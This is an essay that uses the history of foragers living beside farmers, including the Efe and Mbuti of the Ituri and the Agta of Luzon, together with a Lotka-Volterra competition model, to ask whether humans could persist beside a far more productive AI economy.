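# Can humans persist beside a far more productive AI economy? Evidence from foragers among farmers

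## What does a less productive population need in order to last beside a dominant one?

Foragers live mainly by hunting, gathering and fishing. Over the last several thousand years, many have lived beside farmers, who were usually more numerous and got far more food from the same area of land. Some foraging populations disappeared within a few centuries of the farmers' arrival, while others lasted. In *Power and Property in Twenty-First Century Foragers*, the anthropologist Richard Lee cites peoples in India, Southeast Asia and East Africa who kept foraging while trading with farming and market societies for hundreds of years.

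Humans may come to live beside AI much as foragers lived beside farmers. At the end of 2026, AI systems often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of those companies' research. If such systems came to do most of the world's production, humans would be the less productive population, living beside an economy that could outgrow them. The comparison is loose, because farmers are people who eat, marry and grow old and AI systems are not, but there is a long record of what happened to foragers who lived beside farmers.

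### Encapsulation

Anthropologists call a small people "encapsulated" when it lives inside a larger, stronger society on which its options depend. James Woodburn, who worked among the Hadza of Tanzania, asked in a 1988 essay whether the social organisation of African hunter-gatherers is best understood as a product of encapsulation. Lee, who takes the term from Woodburn, applies it even to foragers who still occupy their ancestral land and can use its resources, because they are a minority within a larger system.

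Lee treats encapsulation as the political side of a wider loss of autonomy, and commercialisation (production for sale instead of for use) as the economic side. A society is economically dependent if it cannot reproduce itself without another society. Trade alone does not make it dependent, since all societies trade. Political autonomy depends on whether the stronger society is willing to leave the weaker one alone, and whether the weaker one could resist if it were not. A people can therefore be able to feed itself and still have no say over its future. Lee adds that a dominant society sometimes leaves a people to its own routines because it wants the goods or services they supply, and that an observer will find this hard to tell from autonomy that the people maintains by its own strength.

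In Lee's account, encapsulation is "not an endpoint, but rather a stage" on the way to full integration, during which the outline of the old independence is still visible. If so, persistence is temporary, though the pace of integration and people's responses to it have varied a great deal. Wolde Gossa Tadesse's *Introduction* to the volume that contains Lee's chapter describes how peoples of southern Ethiopia reacted to conquest in the 1890s and to later pressure on their land. Some fled to friendly neighbours, some rebelled, and some took their land claims to the authorities. Others kept a degree of autonomy by thoroughly avoiding outsiders, but this left them with no influence on the policies that affected them.

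### What lasts, and by what arrangement

"Survival" can mean at least four things: individuals may stay alive, they may leave descendants, they may remain a separate society, and that society may keep control over its own affairs. A population can keep some of these and lose others. In western New South Wales, according to fieldwork that Lee reports, Aboriginal people have kept a distinctive system of sharing although they have not lived independently by hunting and gathering for at least a century. They have stayed alive, left descendants and kept much of their separate society, but they have largely lost control over their own affairs. For Stone Age Europe, Aoki (2020), in *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic*, cites ancient DNA from early farmers in Spain whose ancestry was more than 95% Anatolian, with a small remainder from western European foragers.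 Those foragers had descendants in the farming villages but did not survive there as a separate society.

Anthropologists disagree about why a separate society holds together under these conditions. Thomas Gibson, as Lee reports, thinks former foragers developed their ethic of sharing in response to encapsulation, in opposition to the competitive values around them. Lee doubts this, because foragers who were never encapsulated have the same ethic. The answer affects how long a society can stay separate, since a surrounded people could develop the ethic anew if Gibson is right, but would depend mainly on inherited values if Lee is.

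Four arrangements recur in the history of foragers and farmers. The first is exchange, in which each side supplies something the other wants. The second is dependence, in which the weaker side can no longer live without the stronger, which can easily do without it. The standard example is the Agta of the Philippines, who came to rely on farmers' rice. The third is refuge, which means land or resources that the dominant population leaves alone because they are of little use to it or because a rule protects them. The fourth is absorption, in which the separate population is lost as its members join the larger one. A people may live under several of these at once, and a simple model from ecology helps distinguish their effects.

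### Competitive exclusion

*The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) holds that "complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations that do not interbreed share a territory and make their living in exactly the same way, the one that multiplies even slightly faster will eventually displace the other entirely. Hardin illustrates this with a bank that has two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Each time their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates half, taking from each in proportion to their holdings. In the end, the depositor earning 2.01% has all the money.

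The principle determines the eventual outcome but not how long it takes. At those rates, the ratio of the first depositor's savings to the second's halves about once every 7,000 years. At growth rates of 1% and 3%, it halves about every 35 years.

The competitive exclusion principle does not apply if a population makes its living differently from its competitor, lives somewhere else or intermarries with it, since each of these removes one of the principle's conditions. Hardin accordingly restated the principle as saying that ecological differentiation is necessary for coexistence. He acknowledged that no observation could refute it, because an ecologist who finds two similar species living together will look for a difference between them. The principle is therefore less useful for predicting whether foragers can last beside farmers than as a reason to find out what differed between them.

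### A model of two populations

The standard model of competition goes back to Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra in the 1920s. It can be built up one term at a time.

Take the weaker population by itself. It has N2 members, and its territory has room for K2 of them. When it is small it grows at a rate r, and growth slows as the places fill:

growth per head = r × (1 − N2/K2)

Now add a dominant population with N1 members and a ceiling of its own, K1. Each of its members takes up c of the weaker side's places:

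growth per head = r × (1 − (N2 + c × N1)/K2)

LibreTexts' *Lotka-Volterra formulation*, a page of an open biology textbook, explains that a coefficient of 2 means each competitor hinders a population as much as two of its own members would, while a coefficient of one half means two competitors do as much harm as one of its own members. The coefficient, c, is high for a farmer who clears a patch of forest where a forager family used to hunt, and low for a farmer on a flood plain that foragers seldom visited.

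The textbook model leaves out trade. The simplest way to add it is to let each member of the dominant population give back m places by supplying grain, iron or paid work that lets more foragers live on the same land. The net burden per member is then c − m. Some members of the weaker population also leave each year to join the dominant one, at a rate a, which is subtracted from the weaker population's growth rate.

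The test is what happens when the weaker side is already small and the dominant side is at its ceiling. In that situation N2 is close to zero and N1 equals K1, so the weaker side recovers only if

r × (1 − (c − m) × K1/K2) > a

After a bad decade, a population recovers if it passes this test and keeps shrinking if it fails. LibreTexts gives the same criterion for coexistence in general, that each population must be able to increase from low numbers while the other is at its ceiling. It also warns against the more familiar rule that each population must inhibit its own growth more than the other's, which is false when the two ceilings differ.

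One exception is that an established population can keep a newcomer from ever gaining a foothold, because for some values of the coefficients the winner depends on the starting numbers. To do so, it has to crowd the newcomer very hard. If the land could hold 5,000 farmers or 1,000 foragers, each forager would have to take up more than five farmers' places to keep farmers out.

### Worked numbers

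As an invented example, suppose the weaker population grows at 2% a year when it has room, and its territory holds 1,000 people. The dominant population has a ceiling of 2,000 and a net burden of 0.2, so at its ceiling it takes up 400 of the 1,000 places (2,000 × 0.2). That leaves 60% of the territory, so the weaker population grows at 1.2% a year (2% × 0.6) when its numbers are low. It lasts as long as fewer than 1.2% of its members leave each year. Its numbers settle at 600 if nobody leaves and at 350 if 0.5% leave each year.

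If the dominant side's ceiling rises to 5,000, through better crops or more cleared land, and nothing else changes, the dominant side occupies 5,000 × 0.2 = 1,000 places. That is all of them, so the weaker side cannot bear any loss. The table gives the highest yearly rate of leaving that the weaker side can withstand for several ceilings and net burdens.

| Dominant side's ceiling (K1) | Net burden 0.2 | Net burden 0.1 | Net burden 0.05 |
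|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 5,000 | none | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | shrinks 2% a year even if nobody leaves | none | 1.0% |

Each time the dominant side doubles, the net burden must halve for the weaker side to stay where it was. The weaker side can be squeezed even if no one on the dominant side wishes it harm.

### Where each arrangement enters

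Trade enters the condition through m, the number of places each member of the dominant population gives back. If m is larger than c, the number each one takes, then c − m is negative and growth of the dominant population helps the weaker side. Much depends on whether the gains from trade keep pace with that growth. With c = 0.6 and m = 0.4, the net burden is the 0.2 used above, and trade with 2,000 farmers supplies 800 places. If farmers will buy only so much game and honey, and the 800 stays fixed while their number rises to 3,000, they take 1,800 places and return 800. That net loss of 1,000 places uses up the weaker side's margin. If trade had grown in proportion to the number of farmers, the margin would have lasted until there were 5,000.

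Observers can miss dependence because the net burden does not reveal it. For example, two peoples who each face 2,000 farmers can have the same net burden of 0.2, one with c at 0.3 and m at 0.1, the other with c at 0.6 and m at 0.4. Both can bear losses of 1.2% a year while trade continues. If trade stops, the first people can still grow at 0.8% a year from low numbers, but the second shrinks by 0.4% a year even if nobody leaves. Only the second is dependent in Lee's sense, and its numbers before trade stopped would not have shown this.

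Refuge lowers c, at best to zero. It helps to apply the condition to each kind of land separately, as an experiment on mosquitoes illustrates. In 1991, Todd Livdahl and Michelle Willey measured how strongly the larvae of a native American species and the invading Asian tiger mosquito compete in water from tree holes and from discarded tyres. According to their figures, reproduced in the textbook chapter *Direct species interactions*, the native has a ceiling of about 43 in tree-hole water, and a full population of the invader takes up about 22 of those places, so the native can recover from low numbers. It cannot recover in tyre water, where its ceiling is about 33 and the invader takes up the equivalent of 38. The native should therefore last in tree holes however many tyres it loses.

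The same holds for people. If 300 of the foragers' 1,000 places lie in swamp or steep forest that farmers cannot use, foragers can last in that refuge if r exceeds a, whatever the farmers' ceiling. With 0.5% leaving each year, 225 people remain in the refuge whether 5,000 or 50,000 farmers live outside. This protection lasts only as long as farmers cannot use the land, and a new crop that grows on steep slopes would bring c back into the condition.

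The term a represents absorption. Unlike the other losses, absorption shrinks only the separate society, because those who leave are alive and may have many children. In an earlier farmer–forager model that Aoki and two co-authors proposed in 1996, foragers and farmers did not compete, and conversion to farming alone decided whether the foragers lasted. According to *Spreading properties of a three-component reaction-diffusion model for the population of farmers* (2018), the forager population in that model disappears if the conversion rate is high enough and continues alongside the farmers if it is low enough.

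Aoki's 2020 version adds competition. Its condition for the foragers' survival is the inequality above with different symbols and no trade term. But in this version foragers convert through contact with farmers, so the rate of leaving rises with the number of farmers. As farmers multiply, the foragers therefore face more competition and also leave faster. In the invented example, suppose 0.5% of foragers leave each year when there are 2,000 farmers. If that rate stayed fixed, the foragers could last until the farmers' ceiling reached 3,750. If it rose in proportion to the number of farmers, the limit would be about 3,080.

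### How the model compares with prehistory

Aoki also modeled a case in which the land can hold fifteen times as many farmers as foragers. In this case, the foragers survive behind the advancing farmers at about 81% of their former density. Coexistence at this ratio requires that the two populations barely affect each other's livelihoods. Here, each farmer takes up only 1/150 of a forager's place, and the rate of leaving is 15% of the foragers' growth rate. Aoki mentions archaeological evidence of such limited contact from central and western Europe, where early farmers settled in areas that foragers had used only lightly.

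Genetic estimates support this. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, compared simulations with the genomes of 67 prehistoric Europeans. They estimate that the farmers' effective population was about five times the foragers', that the two groups competed little, and that mixing increased locally over time. Effective population size reflects how many people contribute to later generations, not a head count, so the fivefold ratio can't be directly substituted for K1/K2. If K1/K2 were also about five, the foragers would have had no margin at a net burden of 0.2 and a comfortable one at 0.05. The low competition and increased mixing suggest that the foragers ceased to be a separate population more through absorption than through being crowded out.

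Prehistory also offers evidence of how long foragers can last beside farmers. In *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar model to radiocarbon dates from three regions. In the fitted model, foragers disappeared on average about 340 years after the start of the process in eastern Iberia, 520 years on the Japanese island of Kyushu and 735 years in Denmark. For Denmark, more than half of the runs that matched the data still had foragers at the end of the period. The researchers set out to model the common pattern of foragers eventually vanishing, so the fits estimate how long this took but are poor evidence that it had to happen.

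Two of their findings bear on the inequality. First, the median growth rate for foragers was below 1% a year in all three regions. That is half or less of the 2% in the invented example, and would cut the tolerable loss there from 1.2% to 0.6% or lower. Second, a population can fail the test and still coexist with a dominant one for centuries. A small population that can tolerate losses of 1.2% a year but suffers losses of 1.5% shrinks by 0.3% a year and takes about 230 years to halve. An observer partway through would see two populations living side by side and might well call the arrangement stable.

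The fits cannot show which arrangement failed, because the term that Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues call mortality covers fighting, disease, hunting grounds lost to farming, and emigration from the region. In the notation used here, it combines c, a and deaths that belong to neither.

### From farmers to an AI economy

To apply the condition to humans, *N1* becomes the size of the AI economy instead of a number of people, and a "place" becomes the land, energy and goods that one person needs to live. Each unit of that economy uses up *c* places and gives back *m* through wages, purchases or transfers. A refuge would be any resource the AI economy leaves to humans. The meaning of *a* is less obvious, because a forager can join the farmers by marrying one, but it is unclear what joining an AI economy as a member would involve.

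### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out force. In it, a people disappears because others occupy its places or because its members leave, never because someone kills or expels them. Lee notes that the Twa of Rwanda, a people of former foragers, suffered disproportionately heavy losses in the 1994 genocide, although they were few and politically unthreatening. Under the model, such a population should be safe.

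The model also leaves out prices. It treats m as a constant, but what trade gives back depends on how much grain a basket of forest goods buys. If farmers begin to raise their own animals, or traders bring a cheaper substitute, m falls even if neither population changes in size. It can also rise if the weaker side has something that becomes scarce.

Law can also hold c at zero on land that farmers would gladly plough, but it can equally do the reverse. Lee quotes Woodburn as writing that farmers and herders "freely, even casually" dispossess central African foragers of land because they do not recognise the foragers' rights to it. Elsewhere, Lee observes, indigenous peoples have successfully challenged discrimination in court, and their campaigns have led to negotiations with governments over land rights and compensation. Those courts and governments belong to the dominant society, which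 can change the rules they apply.

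## How did trade hold foragers and farmers together?

In the model, a single number, *m*, represents everything that trade does for the weaker population. Anthropologists have recorded this kind of trade in unusual detail in the Ituri forest, in the northeast of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Several foraging peoples, whom outsiders have long called Pygmies, live there, and each trades with particular farming neighbours. The Efe hunt with bows and live beside the Balese, also called the Lese. The Mbuti, in the centre and south of the forest, hunt with nets and trade mainly with the Bila. Most of the measurements date from the 1970s and 1980s, before the region's civil wars.

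Exchange is mutualistic if it leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other. That depends on each side's outside option, which is what it would have if it stopped trading. For the foragers of the Ituri, the outside option depends largely on whether people can feed themselves in a rainforest without farmers, which anthropologists have debated since the 1980s.

### "My villager"

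*Why Efe Girls Marry Farmers?* (Terashima 1987) describes the partnership between Efe foragers and Balese farmers, based on fieldwork in Andiri, a village of about 250 Balese with some 200 Efe camped around it. Each Efe man has one Balese partner, whom he calls *muto-maia*, "my villager". Sons on both sides inherit the tie from their fathers. Partners speak of each other's families as kin, so a villager calls his partner's daughter "my daughter" and she calls him "my father". The tie does not depend on staying in one place. The Balese of Andiri had settled there only a few decades earlier, and many of the Efe had come with them.

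The Efe bring the Balese meat, honey and mushrooms, and also work for them. Efe men help clear forest for new fields. Efe women plant, weed and harvest, fetch water and firewood, and collect materials for repairing houses. The Balese give the Efe cassava, plantains, rice, peanuts, iron tools, cloth and tobacco. They also intervene on behalf of their Efe partners in disputes over fines or taxes.

Although men inherit the partnerships, women do most of the trading. According to *The Mbuti of Northeast Zaire*, an article from the indigenous rights organisation Cultural Survival, Efe women start, negotiate and end most exchanges, usually with Balese women. They carry home loads of up to three quarters of their body weight, which limits where the Efe can live. The best hunting is far from the villages, but most camps are within four hours' walk of one, and husbands and wives sometimes disagree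 about where to camp.

Exchange between partners looks like gift-giving. An Efe woman whose family has meat or honey takes some to the villager's household. If she has nothing, she goes anyway and comes home with food. Nobody names a price, though both sides expect a return. She may help with the cooking or weed a field, and Terashima thinks it misleading to count this as payment for that day's plantains, even though the friendship would suffer without her help. The Efe mostly barter with other villagers, exchanging meat for cassava on the spot, so they are used to bargaining.

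Terashima attributes the difference to timing. An Efe family needs starch every day, but meat and honey come irregularly. In Cultural Survival's *Forest Foragers*, a portrait of one Efe camp, bow hunts succeed only about a third of the time. If the family had to trade that day's catch for every meal, it would go hungry whenever a hunt failed. Under the partnership, the villager instead supplies food steadily on credit, and the Efe give meat, honey and labour in return when they can.

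The repayment often looks too small. Many Balese complain that their Efe are useless, and an Efe man may go a long time without bringing his Balese partner any meat. Patrick Putnam, who wrote about the Ituri in 1948, thought that the Efe had once been useful as scouts who warned of raiding parties, and that the farmers kept providing for them after colonial rule ended the raids. Terashima argues that a Balese man gains claims he can use later to ask for help, form alliances with other families, and help make Efe women available as wives for other Balese men. Comparing only the meat with the cassava therefore underestimates what the farmers get.

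### How much food the trade supplies

Robert Bailey and Nadine Peacock found that farm food supplied about two thirds of the calories eaten by one Efe population, though Terashima, who cites the figure, does not describe how they measured it. Bailey and Aunger (1989), in *Net Hunters vs. Archers*, put the share above 60% for both Efe and Mbuti. In their own 1987 fieldwork, Bailey and Aunger noted when people left camp, weighed what those people carried home, converted this to edible weight and looked up the calories in food tables. Their conversion values came from Bailey and Peacock, which suggests that the two-thirds figure also rests on weighed food.

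A separate count of game supports the same conclusion. In 1975, Terashima reports, Mitsuo Ichikawa recorded the catch of a net-hunting band of 26 adults and 19 children for 27 days. They killed 895 kilograms of animals, which provided about 30,000 kilocalories of edible meat a day, enough to feed only 15 adults. The band traded nearly half of the meat for farm food, which gave them about three times the calories they would have had from the meat alone.

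Bailey and Aunger also measured the hourly return on women's time. Mbuti women help hunt by driving animals into nets, while Efe women rarely hunt. The two groups' hunting methods yield almost the same amount of meat per person per hour, so the yield does not explain why Efe women hunt less. The table gives the returns in kilocalories per hour.

| | Hunting, if she eats the meat | Hunting, if she trades the meat | Working in a farmer's garden |
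|---|---|---|---|
| Mbuti woman | 504 | 2,620 to 4,133 | 1,149 |
| Efe woman | 479 | 958 | 2,097 |

Mbuti women did best by hunting, while Efe women did best by working in farmers' gardens, because the two groups had different terms of trade (how much of the farmers' goods their own goods could buy). A calorie of meat bought between five and eight calories of farm food among the Mbuti but only two among the Efe. The Mbuti lived on a main truck route near a town of 18,000 people, where many customers wanted meat. The Efe lived on a road that had carried no commercial traffic for twenty years, beside farmers who had larger gardens and needed more help in them.

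These rates come from only three exchanges for the highest Mbuti figure, twenty for the lower one and eight for the Efe, but two other facts support them. Meat sold for more cash in the net hunters' areas, at 200 to 300 zaires for a standard cut against 150 in the archers' areas. At the lower Mbuti rate, a band that ate half its meat and traded the other half would have 3.1 times the calories of the meat alone, close to what Ichikawa found.

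Even the Efe, with their poorer terms, doubled the calories from an hour's hunting by trading the meat, and a woman could double them again by working in a garden. Meat is also worth trading because the body makes poor use of protein as its main source of energy, so people cannot live mainly on lean meat. Hart and Hart, who studied the Mbuti for five years, point to the "starvation camps" that the explorer Henry Stanley described in 1890, where people died in the Ituri surrounded by game. The animals the Mbuti catch have little fat. According to *The Ecological basis of hunter-gatherer subsistence in African Rain Forests*, the forest offers almost no calorie-rich fruits and seeds for five months of the year, and honey is scarce in the same months. The Mbuti can hunt all year, but they lack starch, which the farmers grow.

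### Could people live in the rainforest without farmers?

In 1986, Hart and Hart argued from this shortage that the Ituri's primary forest could probably not have supported many foragers before farmers arrived. Almost all the oil-rich plant foods that the Mbuti gathered grew in secondary forest, which grows where people have cleared trees. Farmers had thus made the forest more habitable for foragers both by growing starch and by leaving old fields behind.

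Thomas Headland, who had lived among the Agta of the Philippines, generalized the argument in 1987. He held that wild yams and other starchy plants are too scarce in tropical rainforests for people to live there independently. Bailey and several colleagues added in 1989 that nobody had observed a group living in rainforest purely by foraging, and that there was no good evidence anyone had done so in the past. If they were right, rainforest foragers never had an independent life to go back to, and without trade they would have had to leave the forest or starve.

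Serge Bahuchet and others answered in 1991 that some forests west of the Ituri hold enough yams to feed a band. *Addressing the wild yam question* (Hiroaki Sato, Kawamura and colleagues, 2012) describes a later test of this with the Baka, a foraging people of Cameroon who now also farm. On two trips, Baka volunteers lived in the forest for twenty days with no farmed or bought food except salt and pepper. Six couples went in August 2003 and eight in October 2005, some with children. The researchers weighed the adults every morning and all the food that came into camp.

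The Baka ate well, getting roughly 2,500 to 2,900 kilocalories per adult per day, with over 60% from wild yams, 15 to 20% from game and about a tenth from nuts. Most kept their weight or gained a little. A few lost weight, and the researchers attributed the two clearest cases to illness. The couples dug up about as many yams in the second half of each trip as in the first, so they were not exhausting the supply.

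However, the conditions were favourable. The Baka chose a place they knew was rich in yams and fish, in a seldom-visited part of the forest. They had machetes, iron-tipped digging sticks and wire snares. The trips covered only August and October, so they don't show how the Baka would have done at other times of year. The food also took a lot of work to get. On days when a couple went for yams, they brought back roughly 500 to 800 kilocalories of yam per person-hour out of camp, although they also did some other foraging in that time. An Efe woman earned about 2,100 kilocalories an hour in a farmer's garden.

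Archaeology has since weakened the case against independent foraging. Sato and colleagues cite excavations by Julio Mercader's team at sites in the Ituri that people used from about 18,800 to 800 years ago. Dense forest has covered the region for the last 10,000 years, and by the earliest estimates farmers arrived about 4,000 years ago. Sato and colleagues do not consider the record conclusive, but they think Stone Age people very likely lived in African rainforest by foraging alone.

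The claim that nobody could live in a rainforest without farmers therefore looks wrong, at least for central Africa. Hart and Hart's narrower point, that the primary forest of the Ituri could not feed many foragers, is still plausible. Terashima puts the density of foragers in the Ituri at about 0.5 per square kilometre, at the top of the range for African Pygmy groups, and suspects that farm food keeps it so high. Without trade, some foragers could probably have lived where yams were plentiful, but there would have been fewer of them, and they would have worked harder for food.

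Foragers can also grow their own food. The Baka began to do so on a large scale only in the 1950s, although they had long worked in farmers' fields and knew the techniques. Kitanishi (2003), in *Cultivation by the Baka Hunter-Gatherers in the Tropical Rain Forest*, thinks that the wait for a harvest put them off, because foraging or paid work brings food the same day, while a field takes months or years to produce any. They took up farming when relations with some farmers soured, which made produce harder to get, and when the government wanted them to settle. Plantain suited them because it survives neglect. In one settlement, 21 of 26 married men cleared a field in 2000, though two of the fields never produced a crop because their owners were away. Cultural Survival reports that in parts of the Ituri where the old exchange had broken down, Mbuti who tried to farm could not get enough land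 to live on and ended up in the worst-paid jobs.

### How old the ties are

In *Hunter-Gatherers and Their Neighbors from Prehistory to the Present*, Headland and Reid (1989) argued that most foragers had been trading with food producers, and often growing a little food themselves, for many hundreds or even thousands of years. Anthropologists had previously treated trade between foragers and farmers as a recent disturbance of an isolated way of life.

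Their most original evidence comes from language. The foraging peoples of the Philippines, some 25 groups, all speak Austronesian languages, as do the farmers around them. But speakers of these languages reached the islands only around 3000 BC, thousands of years after the foragers' ancestors. The foragers must therefore have given up their original languages for those of the newcomers. This probably took more than occasional barter, since a whole people has to become bilingual before it can drop its first language.

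The foragers' languages also help to roughly date this contact. Nearby farmers mostly cannot understand them, and even the most similar forager and farmer languages would have taken well over a thousand years to drift so far apart. Some of the foragers' languages still have old grammatical features that most other Philippine languages have lost, such as particles that mark a noun's role in the sentence. The foragers must have learned these languages while the farmers still used those features. Headland and Reid conclude that the two groups were in close contact well over 1,000 years ago, and quite possibly 3,000.

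Similarly, all the languages that Africa's Pygmy peoples now speak came from farmers, as Kitanishi notes, and the Efe speak a dialect of Lese. Borrowing can also run the other way. The linguist Robert Blust, in a comment published with Headland and Reid's article, pointed out that the farming and herding peoples who speak Zulu and Xhosa took their click consonants from speakers of the Khoisan languages of southern Africa.

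A change of language is good evidence of close contact at some point, but it does not show that trade was continuous. Headland and Reid think the foragers later moved away from the farmers, causing their languages to diverge. Their archaeological evidence shows that rice farmers lived within a day's walk of the Agta's ancestors by 1400 BC, but not what the two groups exchanged. Spanish reports from the 1740s give more direct evidence of trade, describing Agta exchanging forest products for rice, tobacco, metal tools and pots.

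Bailey and Aunger estimate that foragers and farmers in the Ituri have had close ties for at least 2,000 years. The Lese may have arrived only within the last 400, according to David Wilkie in Cultural Survival's *Life Amidst Chaos*, so the custom of partnership may be much older than the Lese's partnership with the foragers there. M. G. Bicchieri, another commentator on Headland and Reid, thought the remarkable thing about small societies was how they had persisted through so much contact.

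### Why the exchange lasted

The Efe had meat and honey that the farmers could not easily get for themselves. Tsetse flies keep cattle out of the forest, so most meat has to come from wild animals. Honey may be in a hollow branch twenty metres up, and a man has to climb to it with an axe and a bundle of smoking leaves. Farmers can set traps, but they have fields to look after, and few have the Efe's skill.

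The partnership between the Mbuti and village farmers depended heavily on meat, as became clear when other buyers arrived. From the 1950s, traders from outside the forest visited Mbuti camps with food, clothes and cash. They generally paid less than villagers did, according to Cultural Survival, but they followed the hunters into distant, richer hunting grounds and saved the women the walk to the village. The farmers lost meat and labour, and their ties with the Mbuti decayed. Terashima cites John Hart's view that the Mbuti became more independent of the farmers as a result. But they now relied on traders who had no inherited obligation to them and who moved on once the game ran out.

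The Lese also needed the Efe's labour. Clearing forest for new fields is heavy work that has to be finished within the dry season, and the harvest needs many workers at once. The Belgian colonial government increased the demand for labour when it moved the Lese to the roads and made them grow cotton, rice and peanuts for sale. The Lese hired Efe to clear the extra land, and Cultural Survival suggests that this gave the Efe a higher standing than at any time before or since.

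The exchange also depended on farmers being few. At Andiri there were only about five Balese for every four Efe. The farmers cleared small plots and then left them to grow back, so the two peoples hardly competed for land. Cultural Survival reports that such partnerships continued in all but the most crowded parts of the Ituri. In another article, it describes settlers arriving from the savanna as the most serious pressure on the forest and its people. More farmers clear more forest, but a larger population also wants more meat, which is probably why the Mbuti near the towns got better prices than the Efe. A growing population of customers can help the foragers until there is no longer enough forest to supply the meat.

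Personal ties reduced the Efe's risk of running short of food. Each household had an inherited partner in the village, but the women also built up links with other villagers, mostly by working for them. If the partner ran short, the household or the whole band could turn to one of these other villagers, or join relatives whose village had more food. The two peoples were still unequal, and villagers regarded the Efe as closer to children than to adults like themselves. This did the Efe relatively little harm as long as they had the forest to live in and skills that the villagers lacked.

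### When the harvest fails

The credit system protects the Efe when their own hunting goes badly, but works much less well when the farmers' crops fail. Lese farmers fell trees in the dry season and burn them to clear the ground and feed the soil with ash. Wilkie writes that once every three to five years, the dry season is too wet for burning. The farmers then have to clear by hand, plant smaller fields without ash and harvest less. In the hungry months that follow, they often break off the exchange and keep their food for their own families.

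The second part of Cultural Survival's *Forest Foragers* describes such a year for Kebe, an Efe man, and his Lese partner, Taki. Two days of rain soaked the felled trees before Taki had burned them, and his new field was less than a third the size of the last one. Hunger is common from April into June, when the old crop has run out, the new one isn't ripe, and there is little food in the forest. In an earlier shortage, Kebe had gone from one Lese household to another looking for spare food. His wife's milk dried up, and their baby died.

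When nobody nearby has food to trade, families like Kebe's leave the area to find another partner. After a very bad season, some plant a little cassava as insurance for the next year. A good honey season also helps, because everyone puts on weight and families can trade the honey they carry back to the village for weeks or months of crops. Kebe knows how to plant his own field and has sometimes done so, but in most years he prefers to rely on Taki.

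## How did trading partners become dependants?

The Agta of the Philippines had partnerships with farmers much like those of the Efe, but theirs broke down. The Agta live along the Sierra Madre, a mountain range in eastern Luzon. When the anthropologist Thomas Headland moved in with the Agta near Casiguran in 1962, they were hunters who traded meat for rice. By the end of the century, most were landless labourers. Headland followed the change for forty years, while another anthropologist, P. Bion Griffin, worked with groups farther north.

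### The ibay partnership

An Agta man or woman usually had two or three trading partners among the farmers, each called an *ibay*. The Agta supplied wild pig, deer and fish, and helped to clear fields and to harvest and process grain. In return they received rice, maize or root crops, as well as tobacco, cloth and metal goods that the farmers bought elsewhere and marked up heavily. Griffin (1991), in *Philippine Agta Forager-Serfs*, puts the price of a front leg, a back leg and a strip of fat at very roughly four kilograms of unhusked rice.

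As in the Ituri, much of this trade was on credit. A farmer who fed his Agta partners through an illness, a typhoon or a run of bad hunting could take a large share of the meat later. Griffin thinks the old partnerships, which lasted for generations, were often reasonably fair, though some farmers cheated. He counted two payments of maize that were supposed to be 200 ears each, and found 158 in one and 160 in the other.

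Farmers in Luzon needed Agta meat less than the Agta needed the farmers' starch. Unlike farmers in the Ituri, they could raise pigs, cattle and water buffalo or buy canned food, and they ate little meat outside feast days. They also valued wild meat less than farm meat, except in the wet season, when the wild pigs were fat. A farmer could therefore wait for a better bargain, while an Agta family with no starch in camp could not. Agta labour was harder to replace than Agta meat, but mainly for pioneers who had land to clear and few other people to hire.

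### From hunters to labourers

In *Basketballs for Bows and Arrows*, published by Cultural Survival, Headland divides the recent history of the Casiguran Agta into three phases. During the forager phase, which lasted until 1964, the Agta had the forest to themselves and moved camp several times a year. They ate game or fish every day and traded forest products for rice. Some planted small gardens. In 1962, 80% of the Sierra Madre forest was old growth.

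The transition phase ran from 1965 to 1979. Logging companies bulldozed roads through Agta settlements and hunting grounds, and landless farmers from elsewhere in the country came in along the roads. By the end of the 1970s, more than 40 firms were logging in the province. The Agta gradually turned to wage labour as game declined.

The game declined faster than the forest. Headland reported in Cultural Survival's *Agta Negritos of the Philippines* that Agta men spent only 6% of their working days hunting in 1983, when primary forest still covered about half the area. He attributes the decline to overhunting by the Agta, whom outsiders pressed to hunt with guns. In the mid-1970s, helicopters sometimes took Agta men to remote areas to hunt for the military, and in 1975 Headland saw large amounts of dried game leaving for Manila by air. Demand for meat had supported the Agta for generations,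 but demand from buyers with rifles and aircraft helped destroy the supply of game.

Headland calls the years from 1980 onwards the peasant phase. In *Thirty endangered languages in the Philippines* (2003), he writes that since 1990 almost all Casiguran Agta families have lived on or near farming settlements, doing casual work for rice, liquor, used clothing and cash. By then the deer were extinct, only 3% of the old-growth forest was left, and most of the families' protein came from cheap canned fish or from snails that the children gathered.

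### Land, debt and the law

After losing the game they hunted, many Agta tried to farm. Griffin describes two ways their neighbours stopped them. Some farmers forbade the Agta to clear or plant fields, so the Agta had to buy food at exorbitant prices. Others encouraged them to clear fields and then took the land by theft, by force or for a fraction of its value. One farmer told Griffin's team that he meant to help the Agta, but later used threats of force and police action to make Agta families leave fields beside the team's camp when the crops were ready to harvest.

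Headland attributed this to competitive exclusion, since both sides wanted the same land. Griffin agrees but adds a second motive. An Agta family with a good rice field would not need to work for its neighbours or sell them meat cheaply, so farmers gained from keeping the Agta landless even where land was plentiful. But the government wanted the Agta to farm. In 1914, soldiers under an American captain moved 150 Agta families onto a reservation and took some of the men out in chain gangs to clear the forest. In 1975, a military unit tried again to settle the Agta there. These programmes had little success, and they did not remove one obstacle, the neighbours' claims on cleared land.

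Debt tied the Agta to particular farmers. Griffin names tobacco, starchy food and liquor as the goods that mattered most. Most adults were so addicted to tobacco that they refused to go foraging without it. They could hardly grow their own, because it did poorly on the Pacific coast and farmers withheld seed and knowledge of how to grow it. Anyone who did raise a crop would have had to share it. Griffin suspects that dependence began with tobacco under Spanish rule, when lowland farmers controlled its supply, rather than with the older trade of rice for meat, since either side could produce both. The early records are too thin to test this hypothesis.

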